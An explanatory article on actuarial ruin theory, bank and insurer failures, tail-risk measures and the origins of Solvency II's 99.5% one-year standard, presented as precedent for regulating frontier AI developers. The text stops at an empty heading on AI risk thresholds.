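# Ruin theory and tail-risk management in insurance and banking as precedents for AI

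## How do insurers and banks go bust, and what is capital for?

Ruin theory is the branch of insurance mathematics that studies how likely an insurer is to run out of money, and how much capital it must hold to keep that chance small. Tail-risk management is the wider practice, in both insurance and banking, of preparing for rare and very large losses. Both industries have more than a century of experience with such losses, much of it painful, and regulators have turned many of the lessons into law. Some researchers and policymakers now ask whether the developers of the most capable AI systems should work under similar rules.

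Ruin here means that an institution's losses use up all its capital, so it cannot continue. PACICC, a Canadian fund that compensates the customers of failed insurers, keeps a worldwide catalogue of insurer failures. More than 65% of those since 2000 came in clusters, often after a long calm (Recamara, 2026, *1,273 insurers have failed globally since 2000, new PACICC catalogue finds*). An earlier edition, covered in Insurance Business' *Revealed*, defined a cluster as three or more failures in one jurisdiction within three years. It also listed 36 regions where more than a decade had passed between failures, so a quiet decade is weak evidence of safety. The record for banks is longer. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) draws on 5,120 failures in US data from 1863 to 2024.

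### Two balance sheets

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). Capital is the difference between the two. For example, a bank that owns loans, bonds and cash worth 100 and owes 95 to its depositors and other lenders has capital of 5.

| | At the start | Assets fall 2% | Assets fall 5% | Assets fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 98 | 95 | 90 |
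| Deposits and debt | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Capital | 5 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

The bank owes fixed sums, so the middle row stays the same and every loss comes out of the owners' 5. A 5% fall in assets is enough to end the bank, and any further losses fall on depositors and lenders. Most companies can absorb far larger losses. Thimann (2014), in *How Insurers Differ from Banks*, puts the typical industrial company at about half debt and half capital, while some banks before the 2008 crisis had 98 of debt for every 2 of capital. Thin capital also magnifies gains. In the example, a 1% rise in assets is a 20% gain for the owners.

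Capital is a source of funding, not a pile of cash in a vault. The bank has lent out or invested the owners' money along with everyone else's. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, stress that this money absorbs losses instantly and without anyone having to decide: when a borrower defaults, the bank writes off the loan, and the owners' claim shrinks by the same amount. Regulators also count some debt as capital if it ranks behind the depositors, but ordinary debt of this kind takes losses only once the bank has failed. Capital is for unexpected losses, because a bank should already have made provisions for the loans that go bad in a normal year.

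An insurer has a different weak point, which is that it sets its prices before it knows what claims will cost. Suppose it collects 80 in premiums from homeowners in January, its owners have put in another 20, and it buys bonds with the whole 100. (The example leaves out wages, profit and interest.) It estimates that claims will come to 80 and records this as a liability, which insurers call reserves or technical provisions. Its capital, or surplus, is the remaining 20. If claims come to 100 instead, the surplus is gone, even though every bond has kept its value.

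Real insurers often fail in this way. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) covers 180 troubled insurers in 31 European countries. Poor management and weak internal controls were the most common underlying problems. Apart from these, supervisors most often blamed misjudged technical provisions. Dibra (2008) similarly found that inadequate prices and deficient reserves were the leading cause of insolvency in 35 involuntary exits from the Canadian market between 1960 and 2005. The error can build up slowly, as when inflation makes storm repairs more expensive than the insurer assumed, or when people with annuities, which pay an income for life, live longer than it expected.

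### Running out of cash

A firm is insolvent when it owes more than it owns. It is illiquid when it cannot pay what is due today, even if it owns more than it owes. Banks are prone to illiquidity because depositors can ask for their money at any time, while borrowers may take decades to repay their mortgages.

Suppose the bank with capital of 5 holds 10 in cash and 90 in sound loans, and its depositors ask for 30. It pays out the 10 and must quickly sell loans to raise the other 20. If buyers offer only 80 cents on the dollar, the bank has to sell loans worth 25, and the loss of 5 wipes out its capital even though no borrower has defaulted. Each depositor also had a good reason to join the queue, since those who come early are paid in full and the rest share what remains.

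Correia and colleagues set this out in a small model. A bank holds cash C and loans L against deposits D, and each unit of loans eventually pays back θ, interest included. If the depositors wait, the bank can repay them as long as θ is at least (D − C)/L. If they run and exhaust the cash, the bank goes into receivership, which destroys a share ρ of the value of the loans. To survive a run, the bank therefore needs θ to be at least (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L). With 95 in deposits, 10 in cash, 90 in loans and a ρ of 20%, the two thresholds are about 0.94 and 1.18. Between them, the bank survives if depositors stay and fails if they run. A bank whose loans pay back exactly what it lent (θ = 1) is well inside that range. With 15 of capital and 85 of deposits, the thresholds fall to about 0.83 and 1.04. Capital thus covers losses on the loans and also gives depositors less reason to run.

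Runs on solvent banks probably caused only a minority of national bank failures in the United States before it introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s. The failed banks' assets covered on average only 75% of their debts, which suggests that they were already insolvent. Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks made up 8% of these failures if failure destroys no value, and 22% if it destroys a fifth of a bank's value. These estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the true loss from failure. The Great Depression may be a partial exception, since cash shortages seem to have mattered more then. Solvent banks usually survived runs by borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners or temporarily suspending withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in a very fast run in March 2023, had already suffered large losses on its long-term securities.

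Insurers rarely face runs, because a policyholder cannot demand a payout on a house that has not burned down. Life insurance policies with a savings element are the main exception. Customers can often cash them in early, though they usually pay a penalty and may lose a tax benefit. Thimann, an executive at the insurer AXA who was arguing the industry's case against bank-style capital surcharges, saw no wave of such withdrawals in the global financial crisis. But *Insurers must prove bank-style run risk worries wrong* reports that even Douglas Elliott of the Brookings Institution, who thought the worry about runs on insurers was misplaced, conceded that large US insurers had failed because of runs.

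Insurers usually end in what ICAEW's *Similarities and differences between UK banks and insurers* (2023) calls "a long slow death", in which they stop selling policies and spend years paying the claims on old ones. Capital therefore matters most at the end of an insurer's life, when, as Thimann puts it, it ensures that the last policyholder gets paid, whereas in a bank it matters at the start of the trouble, when it can absorb a shock and keep lenders calm.

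### Ruin, and who pays for it

For a firm, ruin is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but never leave. EIOPA distinguishes a near miss, where the supervisor steps in and the insurer recovers, from a failure, where the insurer has no reasonable prospect of becoming viable again. After a failure, shareholders generally lose some or all of their rights and cannot block what the authorities do next. Another insurer may take over the policies, so customers can keep their cover even though the firm does not survive in its old form.

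Average results are a poor guide because a firm can recover from an ordinary loss but not from ruin. A firm with a 5% chance of ruin each year has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, however good its profits are in the other years.

Under limited liability, however, a bank's owners can lose only what they put in. Suppose the owners of the bank with capital of 5 and debts of 95 can choose between two plans. The cautious plan turns assets of 100 into 102 for certain. The gamble turns them into 110 or 90 with equal chances, an average of 100, so it is worse for the owners and creditors as a whole. But the owners prefer it, because it gives them either 15 or nothing, an average of 7.5, while the cautious plan gives them 7. Half the time, the gamble leaves the depositors and lenders, or the taxpayers who back them, with a loss of 5. If the bank instead has capital of 15 and debts of 85,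 the cautious plan gives the owners 17 and the gamble gives them 25 or 5, an average of 15. They now prefer the cautious plan, because their own capital would cover the whole loss if the gamble failed.

Some forces discourage risk-taking even without a regulator. Lenders can charge a risky bank more, and the owners of a profitable firm have future profits to lose. But both forces are weak where they would matter most. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to check on their bank, an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Policyholders have a reason to check on their insurer but are badly placed to do it. Plantin and Rochet's *When Insurers Go Bust* examines four insurers that failed. According to a summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, it argues that policyholders are in effect an insurer's bankers but are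 too dispersed to monitor it, so it may be efficient to give the job to a public authority.

Bank failures also hurt people who never dealt with the failed bank. Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970, and cite an estimate that the median crisis in a high-income country cost around 35% of a year's GDP in lost output over three years. Governments respond with deposit insurance and emergency loans, which further tempt banks to take risks at public expense. The case for regulation rests on this gap between what owners stand to lose and what everyone else does. A capital requirement narrows the gap by making owners put in more of their own money, which absorbs losses first.

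### Putting a number on the tail

To decide how much capital is enough, a regulator needs to measure how large a firm's losses could be. The two main measures are value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). VaR is the loss that a firm has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. ES, which insurers call tail value-at-risk, is the average loss in the cases beyond VaR. The table shows two portfolios, each with 100 equally likely results for the coming year, and lists the six worst results for each in millions of dollars.

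| Loss | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth worst | 10 | 10 |
| Fifth worst | 11 | 11 |
| Fourth worst | 12 | 12 |
| Third worst | 13 | 13 |
| Second worst | 14 | 44 |
| Worst | 15 | 120 |
| **95% VaR** | **10** | **10** |
| **95% ES** | **13** | **40** |

In 95 cases out of 100 neither portfolio loses more than 10, so both have a 95% VaR of 10. Their 95% ES, the average of the five worst losses, is 13 for A and 40 for B. The two portfolios have the same VaR because it does not reflect the size of losses beyond the cut-off. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines both measures for banks in much the same way. The current international rules for banks' trading losses use ES at 97.5%, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. According to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), this is roughly equivalent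 to the 99% VaR of the earlier rules, and the gap between VaR and ES at the same cut-off widens as the tail gets heavier.

### The main rulebooks

The main international rules for banks are the Basel accords, a series of agreements that national authorities write into their own law. The accords cover minimum capital and, since the 2008 crisis, cash reserves. They are drawn up by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors set up in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt collapsed with heavy losses on foreign exchange. The committee's first chairman, George Blunden, said its main aim was to help ensure "the solvency and liquidity of banks" (quoted in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). For insurers, the European Union has Solvency II, which requires enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years, and the United States has Risk-Based Capital.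 The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets global standards for the sector. According to its *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2026), the association's purpose is to protect policyholders and contribute to global financial stability.

People now look to these regimes for AI because the incentives seem similar. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, compete hard, and one that slows down to be careful may lose ground to one that does not. The losses people fear most are rare and very large, so a good record so far proves little. Most of the harm would fall on people outside these companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends finance as a model for handling varied, fast-moving risks, but warns that most risk management was developed to protect a particular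 person or company, whereas society at large would bear the harm if a terrorist used an AI system to develop a bioweapon.

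## How much money does an insurer need to avoid ruin?

Ruin theory began with the doctoral thesis that Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary, defended in 1903. Few people noticed it for the next 30 years, partly because Lundberg wrote mostly in Swedish and the thesis was notoriously hard to follow. The mathematician Harald Cramér and his students then made the theory widely known. Actuaries still start from the Cramér–Lundberg model.

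The insurer in this model starts with a surplus of u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. They follow a Poisson process, which means that a claim is as likely at one moment as at any other, whatever has happened before. The size of each claim, X, is an independent draw from a single distribution with mean μ. If S(t) is the total of all claims up to time t, the surplus at that time is:

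U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

The ruin probability, ψ(u), is the chance that U(t) ever falls below zero, with no limit on how long this may take.

The safety loading, θ, is the margin by which premiums exceed expected claims, so c = (1 + θ)λμ. For example, an insurer that expects 100 claims a year with an average size of $10,000 should pay out $1 million a year. With a θ of 0.2, it collects $1.2 million. (The model leaves out wages and other costs.)

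Without a positive loading, ruin is certain for any starting surplus u, and extra capital only delays it. If premiums are lower than expected claims, the surplus drifts downwards until it runs out. If the two are equal, the surplus has no drift, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. But total claims tend to deviate further from their expected value as the years pass, and eventually they exceed it by more than u.

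### Lundberg's inequality

With a positive loading, the insurer has a chance of surviving for ever, and Lundberg found a simple limit on the chance that it does not. The limit depends on a number R, the adjustment coefficient. Gaier, Grandits and Schachermayer (2003), in *Asymptotic Ruin Probabilities and Optimal Investment*, define it as the positive solution r of this equation, where E stands for the expected value:

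λ(E[exp(rX)] − 1) = cr

The left side depends on the claims and gives extra weight to large ones. The right side depends on the premiums. A higher loading or a thinner tail makes R larger. Lundberg's inequality is then:

ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Ru)

Embrechts, Frey and Furrer give a short proof in *Stochastic Processes in Insurance and Finance* that the probability of ruin is at most exp(−Ru). The proof uses the quantity exp(−RU(t)), which is close to zero when the surplus is large and greater than 1 when the surplus is negative. R is the number that keeps the expected value of this quantity constant over time, making it a martingale. The quantity starts at exp(−Ru). If we track many identical insurers and freeze the quantity for each one that is ruined at the moment of ruin, the average across all of them is still exp(−Ru). Each ruined insurer has a value above 1 and the others have positive values,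 so the share of ruined insurers cannot be larger than exp(−Ru).

Suppose that claims follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that capital is measured in mean claims, and that θ is 0.2. The equation for R simplifies to 1/(1 − r) = 1 + θ, which gives R = θ/(1 + θ) = 1/6. In this case there is also an exact formula:

ψ(u) = exp(−Ru)/(1 + θ) = 0.833 × exp(−u/6)

An insurer with no capital has an 83% chance of ruin. To reduce that chance to 0.5%, it needs capital of u = 6 × ln(0.833/0.005), or about 31 times the average claim. With an average claim of $10,000, that is $310,000, roughly a quarter of the $1.2 million that the insurer in the earlier example collects each year.

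An insurer that charges higher prices needs less capital. With a loading of 0.4 it needs about 17 times the mean claim, and with a loading of 0.1 about 57 times. The number of policies does not affect the capital needed. Doubling the policies doubles the rate of both claims and premiums, so any ruin would come sooner, but the chance of ever being ruined stays the same.

Most of the risk of ruin comes early. With 100 claims a year, the insurer expects to gain 20 times the mean claim in its first year, with a standard deviation (the typical swing around this figure) of 14 times the mean claim. Over 25 years, it expects to gain 500 times the mean claim, with a standard deviation of only 71. An insurer that gets through its first few years has usually built up more than enough surplus to survive later losses.

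### When one claim is enough

Exponentially distributed claims are almost never very large. A claim 31 times the average, enough to use up the whole starting surplus, would occur about once in 29 trillion claims. Real insurance data typically have heavier tails, according to Embrechts and colleagues.

Suppose instead that claims follow a Pareto distribution with the same mean of 1 and a tail index of 2. The chance that a claim exceeds x is then 1/(1 + x)², so about one claim in 1,000 exceeds 31. E[exp(rX)] is infinite for every positive r, so R does not exist and Lundberg's inequality gives no upper limit on the probability of ruin.

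Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin with special emphasis on the possibility of large claims*, found what replaces it. For large u, the ruin probability is approximately 1/θ times the share of the expected claims bill that comes from the parts of claims above u. For these Pareto claims the share is 1/(1 + u), so:

ψ(u) ≈ (1/θ)/(1 + u) = 5/(1 + u)

To keep its chance of ruin at 0.5%, the insurer with $1.2 million in premiums now needs about $10 million, or 1,000 times the mean claim. Reducing that chance further also becomes much more expensive, as the table shows.

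| Chance of ever being ruined | Capital with exponential claims | Capital with Pareto claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | about 500 |
| 0.5% | 31 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 40 | about 5,000 |

The formula comes from counting the record lows that the surplus reaches. Over an unlimited future, it reaches 1/θ of them on average, which is five here. With exponential claims, each record low is on average only one mean claim below the previous one, so it takes an unusually long series of them to use up a surplus of 31. With Pareto claims, the likeliest way to lose 1,000 is in a single step from one record low to the next. The chance of ruin is then roughly the average number of steps, 5, times the chance that a given step is larger than u, 1/(1 + u). In *A Heuristic Review of Some Ruin Theory Results*, Taylor makes the more general point that when the tail is this heavy, one very large claim probably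 dominates the total of all claims.

The approximation can be badly wrong when capital is modest. Konstantinidis (1999), in *Comparison of Ruin Probability Estimates in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, tested it on Pareto claims with a tail index of 3.01. With capital of 1,000 times the mean claim and a loading of 0.2, it was within about 2% of the true value. With capital of 100 times the mean claim and a loading of 0.01, it gave a ruin probability of 0.14%, but the true figure was at least 21%. An insurer with such a thin margin can also fail through a run of ordinary losses, which the formula leaves out.

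### What reinsurance buys

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. The insurer passes on some of its claims but also gives up some of its premiums, which changes both sides of the equation for R. R can therefore rise or fall, depending on the price of the reinsurance.

Suppose the insurer with exponential claims and a loading of 0.2 can buy reinsurance that pays a fixed share of every claim, but at a loading of 0.3.

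| Share of each claim the insurer keeps | R | Capital for a 0.5% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167 | 31 |
| 60% | 0.196 | 26 |
| 40% | 0.119 | 44 |
| One third | 0 | No amount is enough |

A moderate amount of reinsurance helps. If the insurer passes on too much, the reinsurer's higher loading uses up the insurer's profit margin. At one third, the premiums it keeps only just cover the claims it keeps, on average. Ruin is then certain, as it is for any insurer without a loading.

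The benefit is much larger for the insurer with Pareto claims if it buys cover for the part of each claim above a limit. Suppose it sets the limit at 50 times the mean claim and the reinsurer charges twice the expected cost. The insurer can now lose at most 50 on any claim, so R exists again and is about 0.042. By Lundberg's inequality, capital of about 128 is enough to keep the chance of ruin to at most 0.5%, compared with 1,000 before. The cover costs only about 3% of premiums. The reinsurer now bears the rest of each huge claim, so the calculation holds only if it can pay.

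### Putting the reserves into shares

The insurer in the basic model earns nothing on its surplus. Investing it in shares looks like an easy improvement, since shares rise on average. Frolova, Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov (2002), in *In the insurance business risky investments are dangerous*, showed that it can instead make ruin certain. They assumed that the insurer keeps all its capital in an asset with average annual return a and volatility σ, whose price follows geometric Brownian motion, the standard random model of share prices. The result depends on the ratio ρ = 2a/σ². If ρ is greater than 1, then for some constant K and large u:

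ψ(u) ≈ K × u^(1 − ρ)

If ρ is less than 1, ruin is certain no matter how much capital the insurer starts with. *Ruin probability in the presence of risky investments* (Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny, 2010) extended this result to premiums that vary over time and showed that ruin is also certain when ρ is exactly 1.

With an average return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, ρ is 3, and the ruin probability falls with the square of capital. Making ruin ten times less likely takes about 3.2 times as much capital, whereas the insurer with exponential claims and no investments needs only enough extra capital to cover 14 average claims. At a volatility of 30%, the same reduction takes 1,000 times as much capital. At 40%, ρ is 0.75 and no amount of extra capital can achieve that reduction.

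An insurer's ruin can be certain even if its investments have a positive average return, because gains and losses compound. If a share is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by 40%, its average return is 5%, but one rise and one fall leave an investor with 90% of the original money. A volatile enough portfolio usually shrinks in the long run, even though a few such portfolios grow so much that the average across all of them rises. The insurer also keeps receiving claims, including when its portfolio has lost value.

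An insurer can avoid certain ruin by investing a fixed share of its capital and keeping the rest in cash, as long as that share is below ρ, which was 75% in the last example. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov found the same pattern for companies that sell life annuities (*In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous*, 2015).

Risky investments can make an insurer safer if it invests a fixed amount of money rather than a fixed fraction of its capital. Gaier and colleagues give an example with an average claim of 10, one claim a year and premiums of 15. The share price has an average return of 6% and a volatility of 15%. Always holding about 65 in shares raises R from 0.033 to 0.041, which cuts the capital that guarantees a ruin probability of at most 0.5% from about 159 to about 129. The fixed amount becomes a smaller part of the insurer's capital as the insurer grows richer,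 whereas investing a fixed fraction would leave it just as exposed as when it was poor.

This strategy is partly unrealistic because the insurer must borrow to keep 65 in shares whenever its surplus is below 65. It also gives an exponential limit on the probability of ruin even when premiums are too low to cover claims, since the insurer can make up the difference by holding more shares. Gaier and colleagues see this as some theoretical support for "cash flow underwriting", in which reinsurers accept contracts that will probably lose money and hope that investment gains will cover the loss. That support depends on the reinsurer being able to borrow without limit and knowing the average return for certain, and neither is true of any real reinsurer.

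### Where the assumptions fail

Claims are often not independent. A storm or an earthquake damages thousands of houses at once, and spreading business over many customers does not make an insurer safer if the same event can hit them all. In Western University's *Is the insurance industry ready?*, the actuarial scientist Kristina Sendova gives natural disasters and the Covid-19 downturn as examples of events that can set off millions of claims together. If every event causes ten equal claims, each event is in effect one claim ten times the size, and the insurer with exponential claims needs capital of about 310 mean claims instead of 31.

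An insurer also does not know the true distribution of its claims. The capital requirement is extremely sensitive to the tail index, which the insurer must estimate from the few largest claims on record. In the Pareto example, with the mean held at 1, lowering the tail index from 2 to 1.8 raises the requirement from about 1,000 times the mean claim to about 4,500 times. At 1.5, it is about 500,000 times. A purely statistical estimate of the loss to expect once in 200 years is very uncertain because the records are short, according to *How Geosciences become crucial for the Insurance Business* (2013). This is one reason insurers turned to catastrophe models, which simulate disasters that have not happened.

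Underestimating the claim rate can also make ruin certain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the true claim rate is more than 20% above the insurer's estimate. With a loading of 0.2, its premiums would then be too low and ruin would be certain, so its overall ruin probability is at least 1% however much capital it holds. Embrechts and colleagues conclude that an insurer has to keep adjusting its premiums as the risk changes. In *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model driven by a compound mixed Poisson process*, Sakuma and Tashiro (2026) show that when claims have a light tail and the insurer has a lot of capital, the highest plausible claim rates account for nearly all of the ruin probability, even if the insurer is well protected on average.

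Premiums are not constant either. Insurers can raise prices after a bad year, which makes the basic model too pessimistic, though competition may hold prices down and higher prices may drive good customers away. Price rises also work only if the insurer notices the problem. Real claims can take years to settle, whereas the model assumes that the insurer learns and pays the cost of each claim immediately. Firms in the European record of troubled insurers often misjudged what their claims would cost.

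The model also rules out new capital, although owners may rescue a firm that is worth saving. How much a rescue helps depends on the tail of the claim distribution. With exponential claims, an insurer that falls below zero is short by only one mean claim on average, so a small injection of money keeps it going. With Pareto claims, an insurer that started with capital of 1,000 and falls below zero has about an even chance of being short by 1,000 or more. Sakuma and Tashiro prove more generally that if claims have a heavy tail and survival becomes impossible as the deficit grows, then allowing an insurer with a lot of capital to run a temporary deficit makes almost no difference to its probability of ruin.

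The insurer in the model keeps all its profits, and if it survives, its surplus eventually grows without limit. If the owners instead pay themselves everything above a fixed level, a bad enough run of claims can always wipe out the surplus, and ruin is certain in the long run. AXA Research Fund's *Modern Actuarial Risk Theory* describes the resulting conflict between policyholders, who want the company to stay solvent, and shareholders, who care more about dividends.

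### Why regulators look one year ahead

According to *Regulation and Ruin Theory*, the standard theoretical approach to insurance regulation comes from ruin theory, partly because many regulators and practitioners trained as actuaries. But regulators do not usually set capital requirements by ψ(u), because its unlimited horizon would require them to assume that an insurer's prices, customers and dividends stay the same for ever. A one-year measure, such as Solvency II's 99.5% standard, needs a forecast only for the next year, after which the regulator can check the insurer again using new accounts.

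The shorter horizon lowers the capital requirement, most of all for heavy tails. To have at most a 0.5% chance of ending the coming year with a negative surplus, the insurer with 100 claims a year and a loading of 0.2 needs about 19 mean claims in capital if claims are exponential, compared with 31 for an unlimited horizon. If claims are Pareto, it needs about 125, compared with 1,000.

A once-in-200-years event has about an 18% chance of happening within 40 years. Regulators can accept this risk if a struggling insurer has time to raise its prices, find new capital or close to new business before it fails. They can reasonably hope for this when losses build up through a run of ordinary claims, but a single huge claim can ruin a healthy insurer between annual checks.

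Ruin theory is still useful beyond the one-year test. *Why ruin theory should be of interest for insurance practitioners and risk managers nowadays* (Loisel and Gerber, 2012) applies it to the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, in which Solvency II requires insurers to examine their own risks and capital needs. An insurer can use ruin theory to examine how its chance of ruin over several years changes if it pays a larger dividend, buys less reinsurance or moves more of its reserves into shares.

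## What chance of failure is tolerable?

Ruin theory links an insurer's capital to its chance of failure, but someone still has to decide what chance is acceptable. The Solvency II Directive, which the European Union adopted in 2009, limits an insurer's chance of failing to meet its obligations over the next 12 months to one in 200, which is a one-year VaR at 99.5%. The Swiss Solvency Test instead uses a one-year ES at 99%, the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Basel's formula for losses on loans uses a one-year VaR at 99.9%. The European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007) gives financial stability as the usual justification for this stricter level.

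An insurer that falls below its Solvency Capital Requirement is not yet ruined, but its supervisor steps in and takes harsher measures as its capital shrinks. If its capital falls below the lower Minimum Capital Requirement, the insurer loses its licence unless it can quickly rebuild its capital. The Bank of England's *Solvency II review matching adjustment and reforms to the fundamental spread* sets out the premise that an insurer should come through a 1-in-200 year with enough assets left for another firm to take over its policies.

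### Where 99.5% came from

Before Solvency II, EU insurers followed fixed capital ratios from the 1970s. *Developing a New Insurance Solvency Regime in the European Union* (O'Brien, 2006) explains that a property insurer needed capital equal to a set share of its premiums or of its claims, whichever was greater. These ratios gave little warning of trouble. European supervisors reviewed insurers that had failed and found that more than 75% had reported more capital than required up to a year before failing. A fifth had reported more than twice the requirement.

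The UK moved first, at the end of 2004, when its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), introduced a capital standard meant to give property and casualty insurers a 99.5% chance of surviving one year. O'Brien describes this as broadly equivalent to a BBB credit rating, the lowest grade that investors regard as reasonably safe. Insurers complained that they would have to hold twice as much capital as their European competitors. The FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, replied that the existing EU requirements were "hideously low" (Insurance Times, *while UK insurers say they will lose out to EU rivals*).

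The same 0.5% figure entered the Solvency II project in July 2005 as a "working hypothesis". The European Commission also linked it to a BBB rating, which Standard & Poor's gave to insurers with 100% to 125% of the capital it considered necessary. A stricter standard would in effect have required every insurer to have an A rating. Supervisors then tested the 0.5% level on insurers in 24 countries. For non-life insurers, the nominal requirement was 2.5 to 4.5 times higher than the old one, though new ways of valuing assets and liabilities accounted for much of the increase. The industry as a whole already had enough capital to comply. The Commission kept the figure to balance protecting policyholders with keeping European insurers competitive abroad.

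The choice was therefore based on a credit rating and a check on what the industry could afford, not on an estimate of the harm that failures cause. O'Brien said at the time that it would be useful to research whether 0.5% and one year were the best choices, but that it would be very demanding to weigh the costs and benefits.

The 99.5% standard has lasted. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, and according to the UK government's *Solvency II Call for Evidence Response*, no respondent wanted a different regime, partly because replacing Solvency II would be costly and disruptive. The global Insurance Capital Standard, which the IAIS adopted in December 2024, also uses a 99.5% one-year VaR. The EU has since revised Solvency II but kept the 99.5% level. The revision dealt with subjects such as proportionality, reporting and long-term guarantees, according to the European Union's *Recitals of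 amending directive to S II*.

The capital an insurer must hold can change while its official chance of failure stays at 0.5%. PwC's *Regulatory watch Solvency II* describes a change to the assumed correlation between two risks to an insurer's investments: a change in interest rates, and a rise in the extra interest that investors demand from risky borrowers. When the threat is falling interest rates, the assumed correlation is reduced from 0.5 to 0.25. An insurer that needs 100 of capital for each risk separately then needs 158 for both together instead of 173, a reduction of 9%.

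### Why not zero?

Policyholders pay much of the cost of extra safety. Suppose two insurers each expect claims of 100 next year. The first sells car insurance, and its total claims follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The second covers only catastrophes, and its total claims follow the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 from the previous section. Both charge customers 100 for expected claims, plus 6 for every 100 of capital their owners put at risk.

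| Standard | Capital, car insurer | Price, car insurer | Capital, catastrophe insurer | Price, catastrophe insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% VaR (Solvency II) | 26 | 101.5 | 1,214 | 173 |
| 99% ES (Switzerland) | 27 | 101.6 | 1,800 | 208 |
| 99.9% VaR (Basel, for loans) | 31 | 101.9 | 2,962 | 278 |
| 99.99% VaR | 37 | 102.2 | 9,800 | 688 |

Moving from a 1-in-200 to a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure adds less than 1% to the price of car insurance. It makes catastrophe insurance four times as expensive, and many customers would probably go without. They would then bear the whole loss themselves, which is worse for them than a small chance that their insurer fails. A zero chance of failure would take unlimited capital, since neither distribution has a largest possible loss. (Real catastrophe insurers spread their risks and buy reinsurance, so their prices rise less steeply.)

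The table also shows that the Swiss and EU standards require almost the same capital for the car insurer, but the Swiss standard requires about 50% more for the catastrophe insurer. The European Commission accepted that ES was better in theory but chose VaR because most insurers and banks already used it, and because errors in modelling the far tail can make ES unreliable. Insurers with their own approved models may use another measure if it protects policyholders equally well.

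Guarantee funds, such as Canada's PACICC, are another reason to tolerate some failures. Surviving insurers usually pay for them, so they work best when failures are small and rare. The Commission cites an estimate that only 40% of the £12.5 billion owed by insurers that failed in the UK, mostly in the 1990s, would be recovered.

### Three meanings of "1 in 200"

*What is a 1-in-200?*, by a working party of actuaries (Heath, Campbell and colleagues, 2009), distinguishes three meanings of "1 in 200".

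One interpretation of a 1-in-200 chance of failure is that an insurer could survive 199 of the next 200 years. People may then look for the worst event of the past two centuries, but the world changes too much for that to help. Nobody in 1809 could have imagined the attacks on the World Trade Center, since the first aeroplane flight was almost a century away.

Another reading is that one in every 200 equally well-capitalised insurers will fail next year. Heath and colleagues object that this ignores events that hit the whole market. Suppose a country has 200 insurers, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same event, all 200 fail in one year out of 200 and none fails in the other years. Both cases average one failure a year, but no guarantee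 fund could cope with the second.

The actuaries prefer the third reading, in which each insurer has a 1-in-200 chance of failing in the coming year given everything known today about the economy, its business and the availability of new capital. This reading is also the hardest to check against past data. At the time, a syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had at most 16 years of its own figures. Heath and colleagues consider a business whose claims average 50% of premiums, with a standard deviation of 50%. An estimate of that standard deviation from 16 years of data has only a one-in-three chance of falling between 40% and 60%, and the same chance of falling below 30% or above 70%. Adding market disasters from before the syndicate's own records can double or triple the estimate of an extreme loss.

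A clean record is even weaker evidence about rare events. An insurer with a true 0.5% chance of disaster each year has a 92% chance of avoiding one for 16 years. If the true chance is 2%, four times the limit, it still has a 72% chance of doing so. The insurer would need about 600 years without a disaster, under unchanging conditions, to show with 95% confidence that its annual chance is no more than 0.5%.

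The risk also builds up over the years. If the chance of failure is p each year, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.5% a year, this comes to 14% over 30 years and 39% over 100. Annual supervision does not prevent this, because an insurer that tops up its capital to exactly the required level every January still starts each year with a 0.5% chance of failure. To keep the chance below 1% over a century, the annual limit would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

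### A number that nobody can check

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that the 1-in-200 loss cannot be known. Insurers typically take ten or so observations, fit a statistical curve to them and extend it far beyond the data. But ordinary ups and downs may have different causes from a crisis. A 50% fall in share prices might set off a panic that takes them down by 80%, or the authorities might suspend trading and support the economy, so that prices fall no further. Each outcome implies a different tail, and the data cannot show which is right. Nobody can wait long enough to test the result either, so Frezal calls the calculation unscientific and worries that it makes people complacent. He would rather insurers stated their margins of error openly and watched for dangers that their models leave out.

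The main reply is that regulators need a common yardstick even if it is inaccurate. When the FSA asked insurers for their own capital assessments, it wanted all the results at the 99.5% level so that it could compare firms. The EU's trial rules, for example, assumed that share prices would fall by 40% in a 1-in-200 year. Even if this figure is wrong, an insurer with more shares has to hold more capital than an otherwise identical one with fewer, which the old fixed ratios did not require.

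This reply justifies using the number to rank firms, but it does not show that their chance of failure is 0.5%. And if the assumed 40% fall is too small, every insurer that relies on it will be short of capital in the same crash. Comparisons between firms are also less reliable when they measure risk with their own internal models.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds in AI

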